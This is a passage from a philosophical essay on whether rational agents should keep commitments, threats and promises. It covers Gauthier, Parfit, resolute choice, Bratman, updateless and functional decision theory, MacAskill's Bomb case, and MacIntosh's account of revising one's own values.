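Gauthier also has to say which assurances bind the agent. He imagines promising to meet someone tomorrow, come what may, and forgetting that he needs the time to prepare for an important interview. The other person would hardly mind if he didn't come. It would be silly to insist that he must go because he was sincere.

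Gauthier judges whether an agent should keep a commitment by comparing it with making none at all, not with the best one available. Suppose that she offers \$100 for something that she should have known the owner would sell for \$50. If the object is worth \$100 to her, paying for it leaves her no worse off than going without, so she should pay. If she instead kept only the commitments that it was rational to make, she could take the object and refuse to pay because her offer was needlessly generous. Anyone who knew this would be foolish to rely on her offers. The promise to attend the meeting, however, would leave him worse off than having made no promise, so he may break it.

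The test then works as follows:

1. The agent considers the acts that are compatible with her commitment, meaning those she could have intended to do while sincerely making it. She estimates how well her life will go if she does the best of them.
2. She estimates how well her life would have gone if she had made no such commitment.
3. If the first estimate is at least as high as the second, she does the best compatible act. If it is lower, she ignores the commitment and does whatever is now best.

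By this test the second mover should cooperate, since she gets 3 by doing so and would have got 2 if she hadn't committed. The 2 is only a benchmark, since it is too late for her to choose not to commit.

Gauthier applies the same test to the toxin puzzle and concludes that you should drink, because a day's illness and a million dollars are better than neither. Since this strikes many people as mad, he asks them to imagine that the billionaire would accept a more elaborate proof of intention. Just before midnight, someone ties you to a couch with a tube in your mouth, and a timer releases the toxin in the morning. Most people would put up with a miserable night as well as the illness for a million dollars. Making up your mind to drink would get you the same money without the miserable night.

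This shows that the ability to make up one's mind would be valuable. The objector can agree and still say that when morning comes, with the money in the bank and no straps, drinking is pointless. Gauthier replies that the really mad thing is to be the sort of person who wouldn't drink. At this point the two sides disagree about whether an intention can itself supply a reason for the intended act, and neither has given the other a reason to change sides that doesn't already assume its own view.

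### Why threats fail the test

Suppose the farmer's neighbour ignores her threat and stops maintaining the lane they share. If she carries out the threat, they will have no usable lane. If she had never made it, she would have maintained the lane alone, which she prefers to having no usable lane. So she shouldn't carry out the threat, and because she can foresee this, she can't sincerely make it.

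By definition, every threat fails the test in this way, including the defender's. Gauthier had publicly defended deterrence, so he found the result "somewhat embarrassing", though not altogether unwelcome. MacIntosh explains that the second theory was attractive because it allowed Gauthier to keep his defence of cooperation without endorsing a monstrous retaliation. Some critics had rejected that defence because the same reasoning seemed to justify the retaliation too.

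But it also excludes some commitments that look friendly. In MacIntosh's example, the partner becomes 80 percent likely to cooperate if the agent is certain to, so committing to cooperate raises her expected payoff from 2 to 2.6. On the first theory, she should make the commitment and keep it even if she learns that he has defected, because it raised the chance that he would cooperate. On the second theory, she shouldn't keep it in that event, because cooperating would give her 1 and she could have had 2 by never committing. She can foresee this, so she can't sincerely make the unconditional commitment he requires, and she is left with 2.

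With these payoffs, the first theory allows the commitment whenever it makes the partner more than 50 percent likely to cooperate, since her expected payoff is then above 2. The second theory forbids it even if he is 99 percent likely to cooperate, which would give her an expected payoff of 2.98. People can seldom be that sure of one another, so a strict reading of the second theory would rule out a good deal of ordinary trust.

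In an example of Gauthier's own, the farmer can't avoid the risk by adding a condition to her promise. Exchanging help gives her an 80 percent chance of getting 8 and a 20 percent chance of getting 0. If nobody helps, she gets 5. An unconditional assurance therefore has an expected value of 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 0 = 6.4 for her. Her neighbour gets 10 if she returns his help, 0 if she doesn't, and 9 if nobody helps.

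Suppose she promises to return his help only if she is lucky. He can expect 8 from helping her (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0), which is less than 9, so he declines. Only an unconditional assurance would persuade him, and she can't sincerely give one, because keeping it would leave her with 0 instead of 5 if she were unlucky. Gauthier tries to recover some of these lost opportunities by letting agents adopt general policies, but he accepts that no theory would allow them to make every advantageous commitment.

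MacIntosh compares the two theories by Gauthier's own measure, that a rational way of deliberating makes one's life go best, and finds that each has something in its favour. The first theory gives the agent opportunities she would otherwise miss, while the second saves her from knowingly bringing about her worst outcome. The second has a serious drawback in the deterrence paradox, where she has to accept a 90 percent chance of attack to avoid a 5 percent chance of having to retaliate. In effect, MacIntosh says, agents who follow the second theory choose the commitment whose worst possible result is mildest, while those who follow the first maximize expected utility.

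MacIntosh also doubts that the second theory has a principled reason to treat assurances and threats differently at the endgame. An agent who keeps an assurance passes up a better option, just as one who carries out a threat does. The second mover gives up 1 and the defender gives up 100, but that is a difference of degree. The second mover is still better off than if she had never committed herself, though MacIntosh finds it hard to say how much this should count.

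The benefit an agent has already received from a commitment seems to count for something. If past commitments matter at all, she has a better reason to complete a bargain that has benefited her than one that has brought her nothing. But this is a reason to distinguish between commitments when they fall due. It doesn't show that an agent should refuse a very good bet beforehand, and MacIntosh argues that the second theory gives contradictory advice about whether to arrange to have such intentions.

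### Reversion under the second theory

Even the assurances may fail under the second theory. Suppose the partner has cooperated, and the second mover now considers forming a new intention to defect. MacIntosh points out that she gets 4 if she forms this intention and acts on it, but would otherwise cooperate and get 3. The new intention therefore meets the second theory's requirement that forming an intention leave her better off than not forming it. Her partner can foresee this, so her assurance fails as it did under the received theory.

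*Assure and Threaten* gives Gauthier an answer. As long as giving an assurance has left an agent better off, she should choose only among acts compatible with it. That rules out intending to defect, so she isn't free to form a new intention as though she had never given the assurance.

MacIntosh's underlying objection still applies after this answer. Gauthier has changed how the agent evaluates acts, but he hasn't changed what she wants. By her own values, the restriction to compatible acts was useful until her partner moved, and since then it has only left her one unit worse off. Her benchmark is what would have happened if she had never made the commitment, and nothing she does now can affect that. The rule is consistent, and a reputation for following it would be very useful to her. But Gauthier still has to explain why someone who cares only about how things turn out would actually follow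 it at the endgame.

### The coconut

Parfit reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. A disposition can last for years, and it may be useful at one time and disastrous at another. In *Bombs and Coconuts*, he argues that this makes it hard for Gauthier even to state his view in a way that suits his purposes.

Suppose you share a desert island with a man who has a bomb, and each of you can see what the other is really like. He plans to make you his slave by regularly threatening to set off the bomb. You can stay free only by becoming someone who ignores threats, and you manage it. He can see that threatening you is pointless, but in a momentary lapse he threatens to blow you both up unless you give him a coconut.

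Gauthier's early view, which Parfit words as claim (A), was that it is rational to act on a disposition if we acquired it because we reasonably believed that this would make our lives go better. You acquired your disposition for that reason, so you should refuse to hand over the coconut, even though you will die as a result. Gauthier once accepted this conclusion. A drawback of (A) is that a reasonable mistake can commit you to killing yourself even after you have discovered the mistake.

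Gauthier then moved to (B), the view that it is rational to act on a disposition if we have reason to believe that acquiring it did make our lives go better. This is close to the test in *Assure and Threaten*, but applies to a lasting disposition instead of a single commitment. (B) seems to solve the problem, because the fatal threat shows that becoming a threat-ignorer was a mistake, so you may give up the coconut.

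Parfit then adds that if you had not become a threat-ignorer, you would have died some time ago, perhaps by obeying a fatal order. A rescue party has also just landed on the beach, so if you hand over the coconut, you will soon be free. Acquiring the disposition has made your life go better on the whole, because it once saved you. According to (B), you should therefore refuse to hand over the coconut and be killed with your rescuers in sight. (B) thus implies that past benefits can make it rational to do something disastrous now.

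Perhaps you should have adopted a more sensible disposition, to ignore threats except when doing so would be disastrous. Gauthier replies that any exception might have made the disposition less useful as protection. Parfit adds that Gauthier can't welcome such exceptions, because if threat-ignorers may have them, so may people who keep promises, and they could then break any promise that became burdensome enough to keep.

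If your disposition is too strong for you to overcome, that might excuse you for refusing the coconut, but it wouldn't make the refusal rational. Gauthier accepts this when he abandons (A), because he no longer thinks that people should act on a disposition they were badly mistaken to acquire, even if they cannot get rid of it.

Under the remaining formulation, (C), it is rational to act on a disposition if we have reason to believe that having it now is making our lives go better. It is then rational to give up the coconut, because ignoring threats has become disastrous. But Gauthier loses his defence of promises if he adopts (C). Being trustworthy benefits people while they are negotiating an agreement. When the time comes to keep it, the disposition may still be useful if they are negotiating another. The farmer leaving for Florida is not negotiating another, so if she could stop being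 trustworthy just long enough to break her promise, (C) would make breaking it rational.

In effect, (C) applies Gauthier's test after the partner has acted, which produces the reversion that Vorobej and MacIntosh describe. Of the three, (B) therefore suits Gauthier best. Parfit concedes that moving from (A) to (B) does little harm to Gauthier's defence of morality, since most moral constraints have probably not made our lives worse on the whole. The rescue case is also less of a problem if we judge commitments one at a time, because the benefits of one bargain then can't justify a disaster in another. But if Gauthier also wants to judge commitments as parts of a general policy, the policy's benefits accumulate, and he must again explain why past benefits should justify present losses.

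### Cooperation without maximizing

By 2013, Gauthier had given up the idea that rational agents maximize, whether in their acts or their dispositions. His new standard was Pareto-optimality, which an outcome meets if nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. Mutual defection fails this standard because both players get 2 when both could have had 3.

Hurley's *Rational Deliberation*, a review of Gauthier's selected writings, describes the change as a radical break that keeps one central idea, that rational agents try to bring about what they most value. In *Twenty-Five On*, Gauthier rejects the "dogma that individual actions are rational only if maximizing". He finds it implausible that people could interact with full rationality and still miss benefits that some of them could have had without making the others worse off. In *Achieving Pareto-Optimality* (2013), Gauthier argues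 that rationality requires people to cooperate to bring about an agreed outcome, instead of each looking for the best reply to what the others do.

Sugden writes in *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation* that something like this was already present in *Morals by Agreement*. He compares the book's account of cooperation, which Gauthier called constrained maximization, with what economists call team reasoning. In team reasoning, people ask what they should do together, and then do their part.

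Sugden illustrates the idea with two footballers who have no time to talk. One must pass the ball left or right, and the other must run left or right to meet it. They have a 10 percent chance of scoring if both choose left, an 11 percent chance if both choose right, and no chance otherwise. Each should go right only if he expects the other to, so neither can decide just by asking "What should I do?" If they ask "What should we do?", the answer is obviously to go right.

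The second mover has a harder choice than the footballers, since she already knows what her partner has done and would gain by not doing her part. But if she asks what the two of them should do, the answer is still that they should both cooperate, as it was before he moved. The argument about the three times depends on the agent getting a different answer when she applies her test again. On Gauthier's later view she gets the same answer, so in that respect the view escapes the reversion problem.

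But Pareto-optimality alone can't produce this result. Once her partner has cooperated, the second mover can choose between both getting 3 and her getting 4 while he gets 1. Both outcomes are Pareto-optimal, since moving from either to the other would make somebody worse off. The objections to defecting are that they agreed to cooperate and that cooperating is fair. Hurley explains that Gauthier requires fairness and objects to people bettering themselves by making others worse off. By defecting, she would raise her own payoff from 2 to 4 and lower her partner's from 2 to 1.

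It is less clear why the farmer should care about this, since she is indifferent to her neighbour and doesn't value keeping her word. If the reason is that people who accept Gauthier's standard do better than people who maximize, then she has reason to be a person who accepts it. But she will already have the neighbour's help when she decides whether to return it, so we can again ask why she should go on accepting the standard when it no longer benefits her.

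Gauthier's late essay *Friends, Reasons, and Morals* suggests a different answer. He compares morality with friendship, which benefits only people who act for the sake of the friendship and not for what they can get out of it. A true cooperator, he argues, treats her promise as a reason to act and doesn't weigh it by its direct benefit to her. She therefore has no reason to revert. The farmer in the original puzzle, however, gives her promises no weight of their own. Gauthier's later view avoids reversion by adding a source of reasons that the puzzle excluded, so it doesn't show that the farmer's own values give her a reason to help.

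It also gives the defender no reason to retaliate. After an attack, retaliating would leave both sides worse off than holding back, so it isn't Pareto-optimal and isn't part of any agreement between them.

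## Keeping to a plan or policy settled in advance

On Gauthier's later view, the second mover cooperates because she treats her promise as a reason in itself, a motive the original puzzle rules out. Other philosophers leave her values unchanged and argue that she should cooperate because she decided to do so before her partner moved. They have to explain why an earlier decision should matter once a different act would serve her better.

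### Resolute and sophisticated choice

Edward McClennen proposes comparing plans before comparing acts. A plan specifies a choice for every point at which the agent might have to choose. Johanna Thoma explains in *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017) that a resolute agent compares whole plans at the outset, adopts the one she most prefers, and then carries it out. A sophisticated agent instead predicts what she will want to do at each later point and chooses now on the assumption that she will do it.

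Suppose that the second mover's partner can tell which kind of agent she is.

- If she is sophisticated, she expects to defect once he has cooperated. He expects it too and defects first, which leaves her with 2. She can see that reciprocating would be a better plan, but she can't count on herself to follow it.
- If she is resolute, she compares the plans. Defecting whatever he does would get her 2, because he would defect as well. Cooperating whatever he does would get her 1, because he would take advantage of her. Reciprocating would get her 3, so she adopts that plan. When he has cooperated, she cooperates without choosing afresh.

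The two agents have the same values and know the same facts, but the resolute one does better by those values. She also doesn't have to pay for a lock, as a sophisticated agent would.

McClennen recommends resoluteness only in some cases. On Thoma's account, he sees an advantage in it when the agent, at every point along the way, ranks the plan's result at least as high as what sophisticated choice would have got her. The second mover meets this condition, since she prefers 3 to 2 both before and after her partner moves. The defender doesn't, because retaliating would leave her worse off than if she had never made the threat. So the condition supports keeping assurances but not threats, as Gauthier's second theory does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice*, McClennen and Gauthier also agree that someone who did well to plan to drink the toxin is rationally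 required to drink it, which some philosophers count against their views.

### Can a resolution supply a reason?

In his 1991 paper on the prisoner's dilemma, MacIntosh argues against Gauthier and the economist Amartya Sen, but his argument applies to resolutions too. He points out that if the two prisoners agree to cooperate, the agreement doesn't change what either wants, so neither has a reason to keep it.

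A resolution seems no different. If the second mover is free to drop hers, she has the same reason to defect as if she had never made it. If she isn't, the resolution is just another constraint that prevents her from defecting.

Sen had suggested that people could act as if their values were more moral than they are. The second mover might resolve to choose as if she ranked mutual cooperation above exploiting her partner, although she ranks it below. MacIntosh considers two ways of understanding this. The second mover might acquire only a disposition to choose that way, in which case she does best to drop it once her partner has acted. Or she might come to want to choose that way while still wanting the least jail time. She would then rank exploiting him both above and below cooperating with him, and would have no consistent ranking to act on. MacIntosh concludes that she has to replace her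 old values instead of adding to them, and he bases his own solution on this.

The objection assumes that an act is rational only if it is the best one by the agent's values at the time, and McClennen rejects that assumption. MacIntosh therefore shows that a resolution can't help anyone who accepts the usual standard, but he doesn't show that the standard is correct. Once the first mover has cooperated, however, the second mover could compare plans again, and the best plan from that point on is to defect. A resolute agent doesn't compare them again, and McClennen still needs to explain why that is reasonable.

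### When to reconsider

Michael Bratman has the most developed account of when people should reopen a decision. *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* (1999) starts from the fact that people often settle on partial plans in advance and fill in the details later, partly because they have limited time and information. Verbeek gives the example of deciding to attend a conference, which raises the question of how to get there and rules out a faculty meeting on the same day. The decision could do neither if he reopened it every morning. So people tend not to reconsider their plans unless they learn something new.

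Much of this resistance is habitual. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman argues that when someone keeps to an intention without deliberating, we should ask whether the underlying habits of reconsideration are good. He restricts this idea to avoid what the philosopher J. J. C. Smart called "rule-worship", which is following a generally useful rule even when one can see that breaking it would do more good.

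Such a habit could easily lead a farmer to go to her neighbour's field. If thinking it over would be more trouble than any gain from staying at home is worth, she may as well go. But the farmer in the puzzle doesn't need to think it over, because she already knows that staying at home would be better for her, and she knew it when she gave her word. If she goes anyway with this in mind, she looks a good deal like Smart's rule-worshipper.

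Another reason to stand by a decision, according to Verbeek, is that one's later judgement may be worse. In his example, an office worker decides to go home because he doesn't trust himself to weigh dinner against beer correctly while his friends are calling him into the bar. Verbeek contrasts him with Mark, an 11-year-old who finds girls repulsive but has noticed that slightly older boys like them. Mark shouldn't resolve to avoid girls forever, because he has no reason to think that his judgement at 16 will be mistaken. The second mover has even less reason for distrust than Mark, because she already agrees with the judgement she expects to make later, that 4 is better than 3.

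According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bratman also holds that a rational planner generally avoids changing a plan in ways she will regret when the plan is over. This isn't an absolute rule, because regret can be misguided.

The test works well for temptation. In Thoma's example, someone on a coffee break wants to watch one episode of a television show and then get back to work. After the first episode she would want to watch another, and after the second she would wish she had stopped at one. If she is sophisticated, she foresees this and watches nothing, although at every moment she prefers one episode to none. On Bratman's view, she should watch one and stop, because she would regret watching a second.

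The test gives a different result in the toxin puzzle. Suppose you have the million dollars and don't drink. The next evening you are rich and well, and have nothing to regret, so the test gives you no reason to drink. You can foresee this at midnight, so the test doesn't help you form the intention to drink.

The same is true of returning help. A farmer who skips the second harvest and moves to Florida gets 4 instead of 3. She doesn't care about her neighbour or about keeping her word, so she has no regrets. If the neighbour had refused to help her, she might well have regretted being untrustworthy. But that regret would concern what she was like before the first harvest, which she can't change by helping with the second. The defender would regret retaliating, so the test doesn't favour keeping her commitment to retaliate either.

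Bratman's account falls between resolute choice and sophisticated choice. Alberts reports in *Bratman on Intending* that Bratman finds resolute choice too restrictive, because it stops people from responding when they rank their options differently, and thinks sophisticated choice can't explain why a tempted person should hold firm. The regret test explains that well, but in a single encounter between people who care only about the payoffs, it supports going back on the plan.

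### The authority of an earlier plan

Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* (2022) begins with a reason to doubt that commitments matter. A commitment seems redundant if the agent already prefers the act she is committed to, and keeping it seems irrational if she prefers something else. Andreou then examines several arguments that a rational agent can be resolute. Some, like Bratman's, concern when it is rational not to reconsider, while others, like Gauthier's, start from the best way of deliberating.

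Andreou thinks rational agents can be resolute. If so, paying for a lock or arranging a penalty may be a needlessly roundabout way to get the benefits of cooperation, useful mainly to people who are irrationally irresolute.

Andreou also questions the contrast between evaluating acts and evaluating ways of deliberating. What someone is doing at a given moment, such as writing a book, usually extends beyond that moment. She suggests that the more important difference is between evaluating things as wholes and evaluating them through time. She argues that if we evaluate acts and ways of deliberating in the same way, we won't get conflicting answers.

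The harvest shows how this might work. Exchanging help is the farmer's best available course when judged as a whole, and so is a way of deliberating that leads to it. But if we judge them stage by stage, neither is best once her neighbour has helped. The conflict arises when we judge her deliberation as a whole but her act only at the moment she does it. This helps explain the dispute between Gauthier and his critics but doesn't resolve it, because the critics can consistently judge everything stage by stage, and they will point out that the farmer has to decide at a particular stage.

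Many decision theorists hold that rationality works this way. Thoma (2024), in *Preferences*, defines "time-slice rationality" as the view that every requirement of rationality applies to an agent at a single time, and credits Brian Hedden with a book-length defence of it in 2015. If this view is right, an earlier plan can matter at the endgame only by affecting what the agent now wants or believes. The second mover's plan changes neither her values nor her belief that defecting would get her 4, so she should defect.

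Thoma's own objection to resoluteness is narrower, because it concerns people whose values change. After the first episode, the tempted viewer prefers a way of deliberating that lets her watch a second. She may agree that people who never make exceptions do better in life, but by her present values the best policy is to make only this exception. Since she no longer ranks resolute deliberation best, we can't use its being best as a reason for her to resist. Thoma leaves open whether Gauthier's argument works for the second mover, whose values never change.

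Two of Thoma's variations on the farmers show what a binding commitment would require. In the first, a farmer harvests half his field, takes a break, and comes back to find that his neighbour has finished the rest, though the two never discussed it. Even if he knows that the neighbour expects help in return, it doesn't seem irrational for him not to give it. In the second, the farmer did promise to return the help, but the neighbour has since taken a dislike to him and would rather work alone. It would be bizarre for the farmer to insist on helping. So if a commitment binds him, it does so because he made it himself and the other person still wants him to keep it.

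Time-slice rationality has its own problem. Consider someone who prefers computer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay a dollar for each improvement. He starts with C and 100 dollars. After three trades he has C again and 97 dollars, although he preferred each new computer to the one he gave up. Thoma shows that a rule about his preferences could forbid this result if it applied to the whole series of choices, whereas rules that apply to one choice at a time allow it. This is a good reason to think that some requirements of rationality extend over time. But it gives the farmer little reason to keep her promise, because she gets the outcome she likes best by breaking it, while the trader ends up with less than he started with.

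### Choosing a policy from the earlier standpoint

Resolute agents and Bratman's planners act on plans they have actually made. Under updateless decision theory and functional decision theory, which writers on the internet forum LessWrong have done much to develop, an agent should do what she would have wanted to commit herself to beforehand, even if she never thought about it.

A policy assigns an act to each observation the agent might make. Ordinarily, an agent who learns something revises her probabilities and then looks for the best act. An updateless agent instead finds the policy with the highest expected utility by the probabilities she had before learning the new information, and does what that policy prescribes for her current situation.

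Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reach similar results by a different route in functional decision theory. They treat a decision as the output of a function, a procedure that turns information into a choice. Someone who predicts the decision accurately may be computing the same function. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) gives the example of predicting that a calculator will show 76 when someone enters 34 + 42. The prediction and the display agree because both depend on addition, and neither causes the other. An agent who follows the theory asks what would happen if her decision function had a different output wherever anyone computes it.

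The standard illustration is Parfit's hitchhiker. In the version in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026), a traveller with no money is dying of thirst in the desert. A near-perfect predictor finds her and will drive her to the city only if he predicts that she will pay him \$1,000 when they arrive. He drives her there. She is now at a cash machine, and he cannot make her pay.

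The traveller faces the second mover's problem with higher stakes. She is already safe, so by the usual standard she should keep the money. But if she were going to keep it, the driver would have predicted that and left her in the desert.

Suppose, to put made-up figures on it, that she values her life at \$1,000,000 and that the driver predicts correctly 99 percent of the time. Judged from the desert, the two policies compare like this:

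- Pay on arrival: 0.99 × (1,000,000 − 1,000) = \$989,010
- Don't pay: 0.01 × 1,000,000 = \$10,000

An updateless agent still uses these figures at the cash machine, so she pays. A functional decision theorist pays because she treats her choice and the driver's prediction as outputs of the same function. When she imagines not paying, she also imagines that he predicted this and drove on without her.

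The argument that defeated Gauthier's first theory does not apply to these theories. The traveller gets the same answer in the desert and in the city because she does not let her arrival change the probabilities she uses to compare policies.

The same reasoning applies to threats. If the attacker can predict what the defender will do, retaliating is the better policy by the probabilities the defender had before the attack, so an updateless defender would retaliate. Anyone who gave up Gauthier's first theory because of this result has the same reason to reject updateless decision theory.

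### The Bomb case

MacAskill's (2019) *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* presents a starker case. You are the last person in the universe, and you must take one of two open boxes. Taking Right costs \$100. Left contains a bomb that will slowly burn you to death if you take that box. A predictor who died long ago put the bomb there because she predicted you would take Right. If she had predicted Left, she would have left that box empty. Her predictions are wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases.

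According to functional decision theory, you should take Left. Someone who takes Left in this situation will almost certainly find no bomb and save the \$100 that taking Right always costs. Taking Left is the better policy when judged beforehand, unless burning to death is worse for you than losing 100 trillion trillion dollars. Yet you can see the bomb, and you know that taking Left will kill you.

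MacAskill thinks this violates a basic principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, if you know for certain what each option will bring, you should choose the one that brings the most utility. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects to the underlying idea that we should measure the rationality of a pattern of behaviour by how much people gain from it. He argues that in some cases a predictor rewards people for being disposed to choose irrationally, so they may well end up richer even though their choice is irrational.

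The decision theorist Abram Demski argues in a comment on MacAskill's essay that a description of a decision problem should include how people come to face it. We should then judge a way of choosing by how well it does across all the situations that process might produce. In the Bomb case, almost everyone who would take Left finds it empty. Someone who takes Left and burns has lost a bet at extraordinarily good odds, which doesn't show that the bet was bad.

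MacAskill had anticipated a defence of this kind and thought it would also justify clearly bad choices. Suppose you used to believe you preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus, but have since tasted both and found you prefer hummus. If you judged by your earlier probabilities, he argued, you would have to order avocado. Demski answered that this misunderstands what a policy is. "Order whichever I turn out to like" is also a policy, and it does better by the earlier probabilities than always ordering avocado. Updateless agents do respond to what they learn, and they differ from other agents only when someone's treatment of them depends on how they would respond.

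This answers the sandwich example, but the Bomb case remains hard to accept. The traveller at the cash machine kept her side of an arrangement that saved her life, whereas the person facing the bomb gets nothing for taking Left. In the terms of Gauthier's second theory, paying the driver leaves the traveller better off than if she had never been committed to paying, but taking Left leaves the person facing the bomb much worse off than if they had been someone who takes Right. So a person can consistently pay the driver and refuse to take Left. But she can't justify this by Guaranteed Payoffs, because the traveller also knows exactly what each option will bring, and under that principle she should keep her money.

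Another commenter pointed out that MacAskill doesn't say what the predictor's simulation of you saw. If the simulation saw an empty box, it would have taken Left, so the bomb must be there because of a rare error. An updateless agent could then have a policy of taking Left when Left is empty and Right when Left contains a bomb. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory* removes this option by stipulating that the predictor predicted what you would do on seeing the bomb.

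MacAskill would evaluate acts and dispositions separately. On his view, it may be best to be a person who cooperates, even though defecting is the right act. This is close to Parfit's idea of rational irrationality, and it implies that the traveller has good reason to become someone who pays but no good reason to pay.

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory* proposes a compromise, which is to stop presenting these choices as what decision theory requires and instead make one general commitment now, to do whatever it would have been good to commit oneself to. The traveller then pays out of something like loyalty to her past self, even if paying is irrational in the ordinary sense. This is a more believable account of why someone might pay. But the essay describes the commitment as a deep psychological change, after which the agent could not live with having betrayed her past self. Such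 an agent has either locked in her behaviour or come to value something new. In either case, her earlier policy gives her no reason to pay if all she wants is to keep her money.

### Revising the policy after learning of a new possibility

An updateless agent relies on her earlier probabilities. This creates a problem if there was a possibility she hadn't thought of, as opposed to one she was merely uncertain about. Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023), in *Open-minded updatelessness*, ask what a committed agent should do when such a possibility occurs to her. They worry that early AI systems might rush into commitments before thinking of everything relevant, in order to gain an advantage over one another.

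The example is a game of Chicken, in which two drivers head toward each other and each can swerve or keep going. Alice's opponent chooses first, after predicting perfectly how she will respond. She gets 0 if he swerves and she keeps going, −1 if he keeps going and she swerves, and −10 if they crash. If she commits to keep going whatever he does, an ordinary opponent will swerve. So she commits, and then sees him keep going. It only then occurs to her that some opponents might keep going no matter what she does.

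A closed-minded agent ignores this discovery and crashes. An open-minded agent asks what probability *p* she should have given to such an opponent at the outset, if she had thought of him, and which policy would then have been best. Never swerving would have had an expected utility of −10*p*, because she would crash only with the stubborn opponent. Swerving whenever the other driver kept going would have had an expected utility of −1, because both kinds of opponent would then keep going. Swerving is therefore better if *p* is more than one tenth. If she decides she should have considered the two kinds equally likely, the expected utilities are −5 and −1, so she swerves.

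The open-minded agent abandons a commitment only if she wouldn't have made it had she been aware of the possibility she overlooked. She doesn't swerve just because a crash is now certain. If she concludes that *p* should have been one twentieth, her original policy would have had an expected utility of −0.5, which is still better than −1, so she keeps going and crashes. In ordinary reversion, an agent simply maximizes after seeing her opponent keep going, so she always swerves, because −1 is better than −10. Ordinary opponents can predict this, so her commitment never deters them. The defender who allowed for a 5 percent chance of attack can't use the open-minded agent's reason for going back when the attack comes, since she had already considered that possibility.

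Open-mindedness does weaken some commitments. An ordinary opponent who foresees how Alice will react can keep going to make her think of stubborn opponents. If her revised *p* is above one tenth, she swerves, and he has exploited her willingness to think again. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always both avoid such exploitation and follow the policy her improved understanding favours. They describe a version of the theory in which she keeps her original policy whenever changing it would make her exploitable, but they prefer the version that accepts some exploitation. Under the stricter version, she would crash into a stubborn opponent merely because an ordinary one might have been trying to trick her.

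## Keeping it because one's values have changed

Gauthier's first two theories, resolute choice, and updateless decision theory all leave the agent's values unchanged. MacIntosh thinks this is why Gauthier's theories fail, since the same values that favour the defender's commitment before the attack count against keeping it afterwards.

Philosophers often treat the prisoner's dilemma as evidence against the maximizing theory of rationality, because people who maximize do badly in it. In *Co-operative Solutions*, MacIntosh suggests that the players' values may be at fault instead. He proposes that a rational agent changes her values before she commits herself. He first sketched this solution in *Two Gauthiers?* (1989) and developed it in papers over the next four years.

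### When it pays to want something else

Decision theorists usually take an agent's values as given and ask which acts would serve them best. MacIntosh (1993), in *Persons and the Satisfaction of Preferences*, also asks whether having different values would serve them better. On this account, it is rational for an agent to have her present values only if having a different set would not raise the chance of the outcomes she now ranks highly. If another set would raise it, she should adopt that set instead. An act is rational if it maximizes the satisfaction of values that pass this test.

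Most values pass the test easily because people pursue what they want, so wanting something usually makes them more likely to get it. Values can fail when other people see them and act differently because of them.

Suppose you have no marbles and want to get as many of someone else's as you can. He is tired of guarding them, so he offers you five if you come to want exactly five, because you would then have no reason to steal more. If you don't change, you get none. Your desire for as many marbles as possible is therefore a reason to give up that desire.

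In a harsher version, he will give you the five marbles only if you come to hate marbles. You would then get something you no longer wanted. MacIntosh thinks you should still make the change, because a rational agent tries to bring about what she values now, even if she won't be able to enjoy it. People do this when they buy life insurance to provide for their families after they die. The defender's case is easier to accept, because she will still want peace after her values change.

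### The defender's new values

The defender's new values differ from her old ones only in how she ranks her responses to a deterrable attacker, meaning one whom the threat made less likely to attack, even if he attacked anyway. The table repeats the earlier figures for her old values and gives made-up figures for the new ones.

| Outcome | Old values | New values |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 0 |
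| A deterrable attacker attacks, and she holds back | −100 | −200 |
| A deterrable attacker attacks, and she retaliates | −200 | −100 |
| Another attacker attacks, and she holds back | −100 | −100 |
| Another attacker attacks, and she retaliates | −200 | −200 |

She must still prefer peace to every other outcome. If she preferred an attack followed by retaliation to no attack, she would have reason to provoke an attack, and by her old values it would be a terrible idea to become such a person.

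MacIntosh (1992), in *Preference-Revision and the Paradoxes of Instrumental Rationality*, says that the revision should be the "minimum mutilation required". The old values are still the most useful in ordinary situations, so she should keep acting on them wherever she can. She doesn't go from hating harm to loving it. Similarly, someone facing the toxin puzzle shouldn't come to like being ill. She should keep avoiding all illness except the kind she had to intend in order to get a million dollars.

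The solution then works in this order:

1. The defender compares her old values with the new ones, using the old ones as her standard. If she keeps them, she can't sincerely threaten to retaliate, and she expects −90. If she replaces them, she can, and she expects −10. So she replaces them.
2. By her new values, retaliating against a deterrable attacker would maximize. She can therefore intend to retaliate as sincerely as she intends anything else.
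3. The enemy sees what she now wants, and the chance of attack falls from 90 percent to 5 percent.
4. If a deterrable attacker attacks anyway, she gets −100 by retaliating and −200 by holding back, according to her new values. So she retaliates.

The values of MacIntosh's defender have to change before she forms the intention to retaliate. When Kavka argues that a rational agent can't intend to retaliate, he assumes that the agent sees conclusive reasons not to do it. By the time MacIntosh's defender forms the intention, she no longer has those reasons.

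Kavka and Lewis considered whether the defender might come to want to retaliate. They objected that this wish could conflict with everything else she wanted, in which case retaliating would still be irrational overall. MacIntosh replies that she must revise her whole preference ranking, so that after such an attack she prefers retaliating to anything else she could do.

MacIntosh accepts that someone who hates harm has a reason not to become a person who would inflict it, but he weighs that reason against the benefit of deterrence. In his example, retaliating would certainly cause 50 harms, so he values being able to hold back at 50. Coming to want retaliation has a 99 percent chance of preventing 100 harms and a 1 percent chance of leading to 100, so it is worth 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 100 = 98, although the paper prints 97.9. This person's hatred of harm therefore gives her a stronger reason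 to make the change than to avoid it.

### Wanting it for its own sake

The defender changed her values to prevent an attack. If the attack comes anyway, the change has failed, and one might expect her to stop wanting to retaliate. People do stop wanting something they wanted only as a means once it becomes useless. A student who wants good grades only to get into graduate school has no reason to care about them once she gives up on going.

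MacIntosh answers by separating the reason for acquiring a value from what the agent then values. The student wants good grades for what they will bring her. The defender also had a practical reason for acquiring her wish, but she now wants retaliation against deterrable attackers for its own sake. She can therefore go on wanting to retaliate when it no longer does any good.

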